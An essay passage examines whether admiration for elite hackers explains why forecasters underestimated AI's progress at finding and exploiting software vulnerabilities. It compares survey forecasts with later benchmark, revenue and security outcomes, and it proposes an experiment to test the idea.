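Prestige may also matter less to ordinary hackers than the Ptaceks' account of the elite suggests. *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023) found that earning a reputation was among bounty hunters' least important motives, well behind money and learning. People don't always admit to wanting fame, and bounty hunters are a different group from browser exploit developers. But if most hunters choose their targets for money and learning, status can't explain much about which code they leave alone.

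### The reasons forecasters gave

The survey whose respondents underestimated Cybench scores is the best place to look for the prestige effect, because some of them explained their forecasts. Admiration for elite hackers may have influenced their remarks that the test looked hard, but Epoch AI's analyst doesn't mention anyone who appealed to genius or creativity.

If admiration for hackers had held the forecasts down, respondents should have underestimated progress more on hacking than on tasks that inspire no such admiration. They underestimated both by about the same proportion. Measured from the correct starting score, Cybench results rose by 37 points, and respondents had predicted a rise of 27, or 73% of the actual gain. On OSWorld, which tests chores such as adding page numbers to a document, they predicted a rise of 35.5 points, or 74% of the actual 48.

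This comparison assumes that respondents would have predicted the same 27-point gain if the survey had given them the right starting score. If they would have predicted a smaller gain, a prestige effect may still have played some part. But the same people were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, and mathematics is associated with genius at least as strongly as hacking is.

They did much worse on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains part of that gap, though Epoch AI thinks most of it would have remained with a current one. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks to High, which it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. They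 were apparently right about that, but they hadn't expected models to help people without expertise so much. A forecaster looking for brilliance can miss this kind of help to novices, which resembles the surge of first-time finders in the vulnerability records. This question, which was about biology rather than software security, is the only one in the survey where something like the prestige explanation fits the stated reasons.

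Official forecasts give little support to the idea that admiration for elite hackers misled the forecasters. CSET and the NCSC wrote about shortages of data and trained staff, and the 2018 report on malicious AI treated the scarcity of skilled people as a reason to automate. An analyst who writes that hacking will "rely on human expertise" may still be picturing a genius.

### Forecasts that were too slow about everything

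Forecasters may have underestimated AI hacking because they underestimated AI in general, rather than because they admired elite hackers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found large misses in fields unrelated to hacking.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
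| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

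Todd was more optimistic about AI than most people, yet his forecasts were too slow on both tests. He gives two reasons. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last, so he assumed a pace between the old and the new. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, and someone who sees only a two-point gain will expect far too little the next year. Both mistakes would make forecasts about hacking too slow, even if the forecaster had no special admiration for elite hackers. AISI's measurements of security tasks showed the same kind of speed-up.

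Accuracy also depended on who was forecasting. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Knowing about AI seems to have helped. If the prestige explanation is right, knowing about hacking should have helped too, but Todd doesn't score hackers as a group, so we can't check this from his results.

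People don't always underestimate AI, either. In an earlier survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers six years later and judged them, overall, "just right". Forecasters in 2024 and 2025 failed to anticipate that AI progress would speed up in many areas, including hacking.

The mathematics result leaves room for a broader version of the prestige explanation. Perhaps people put too much weight on insight wherever they admire it, including in mathematics. Todd, whose forecast was far off, writes that he had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having genuinely new insights. That is close to the reasoning behind the prestige explanation. But admiration for insight can't explain the misses on revenue or office chores, so at most it added to the error in some forecasts that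 would have been too slow anyway.

### Misleading contests and missing evidence

Forecasters of AI hacking had poor evidence before 2025. The best-known tests were contests, which are a bad guide to searching real software. In April 2025, Claude solved nothing in the qualifying round for DEF CON's tournament. Two months later, XBOW was first in HackerOne's US ranking. A forecaster who relied on DEF CON's tournament, the most respected contest in the field, would have missed that AI was about to succeed at finding vulnerabilities in ordinary websites.

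Prestige may have indirectly influenced Cybench, which took its puzzles from professional contests of the kind elite hackers respect. But each puzzle also ends in a hidden flag, so a computer can mark the answer. Designers who cared nothing for status would therefore have had good reason to use the same puzzles.

Other evidence was discouraging or not public. Early users watched ChatGPT invent flaws in files that didn't exist, and in mid-2025 curl's developers were still sorting through similar reports. Someone who took these as typical had reason to be pessimistic without being in awe of hackers. Most of XBOW's reports were private. The first public zero-day from an AI agent came only in October 2024, so earlier forecasters had no such successes to extrapolate from.

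Many forecasters also seem to have missed how much automatic checking would help. With a good check, a model can be useful long before it is reliable, as o3 was to Heelan. The obstacles that CSET and the NCSC listed would matter most for a system that had to be right the first time. This explanation fits vulnerability discovery especially well, because a validator lets a model find many bugs even if many of its guesses are wrong. But it rests on what forecasters left out, and nobody can say how much their dates would have changed if they had considered it.

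Even experts could be wrong for reasons of their own. The Ptaceks, who had expected AI to need specialist tools, connect Carlini's success without them to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who argued that decades of building experts' knowledge into AI had mattered less than adding data and computing power. On this account the experts' mistake was to overrate their tools, which is some distance from overrating genius. (The "lesson" is too strong for some of the evidence, since Claude 3.5 Haiku crossed simulated networks only after experts had built it the right software.)

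### The elite hackers who built the machines

Elite researchers were among the first to pursue automated ways of finding vulnerabilities. Project Zero helped build Big Sleep, David Brumley's company built Mayhem, and the security firms Trail of Bits and Theori built two of the best systems in DARPA's final. If admiration for the craft led people to misjudge what machines could do, it should have misled these researchers too.

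A defender of the prestige explanation can answer that the builders knew how much of the job was drudgery and that only outsiders were fooled. That is reasonable, but the explanation then depends entirely on the outsiders, and those who wrote down their reasons mostly gave other ones. The builders are also a selected group, because hackers who thought machines would never do the job didn't build any, and their forecasts mostly went unrecorded.

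The prestige explanation fits only some of the errors. As it predicts, forecasts about finding flaws were mostly too slow, and the NCSC was about right on exploit writing. But the NCSC also underestimated AI's ability to move between machines, which brings hackers much less prestige than a browser exploit. AISI, whose staff test AI hacking for a living, expected AI to take longer than it did to carry out a whole simulated intrusion.

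Ranking the tasks by how much hackers admire them would have given the right order of events. AI systems first found flaws in bulk and later produced exploits for fully defended browsers, the most admired work of all, while GPT-6 Astra still failed Irregular's elite challenges. A forecaster using this ranking would have gone wrong by expecting years between steps, since browser exploits came less than a year after bulk discovery. General underestimation of AI explains that mistake at least as well as admiration for hackers does.

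Going further would require forecasts from before October 2024 that gave both a date for the first AI-found zero-day in real software and the forecaster's reasons. The surveys that collected reasons asked about test scores, and Bugcrowd asked hackers about creativity but didn't ask them for dates. Researchers could still isolate the effect of admiration with an experiment in a field where AI hasn't yet succeeded. They could describe the same task to one group as a feat of elite skill and to another as a long checking job, then compare the dates the two groups forecast.
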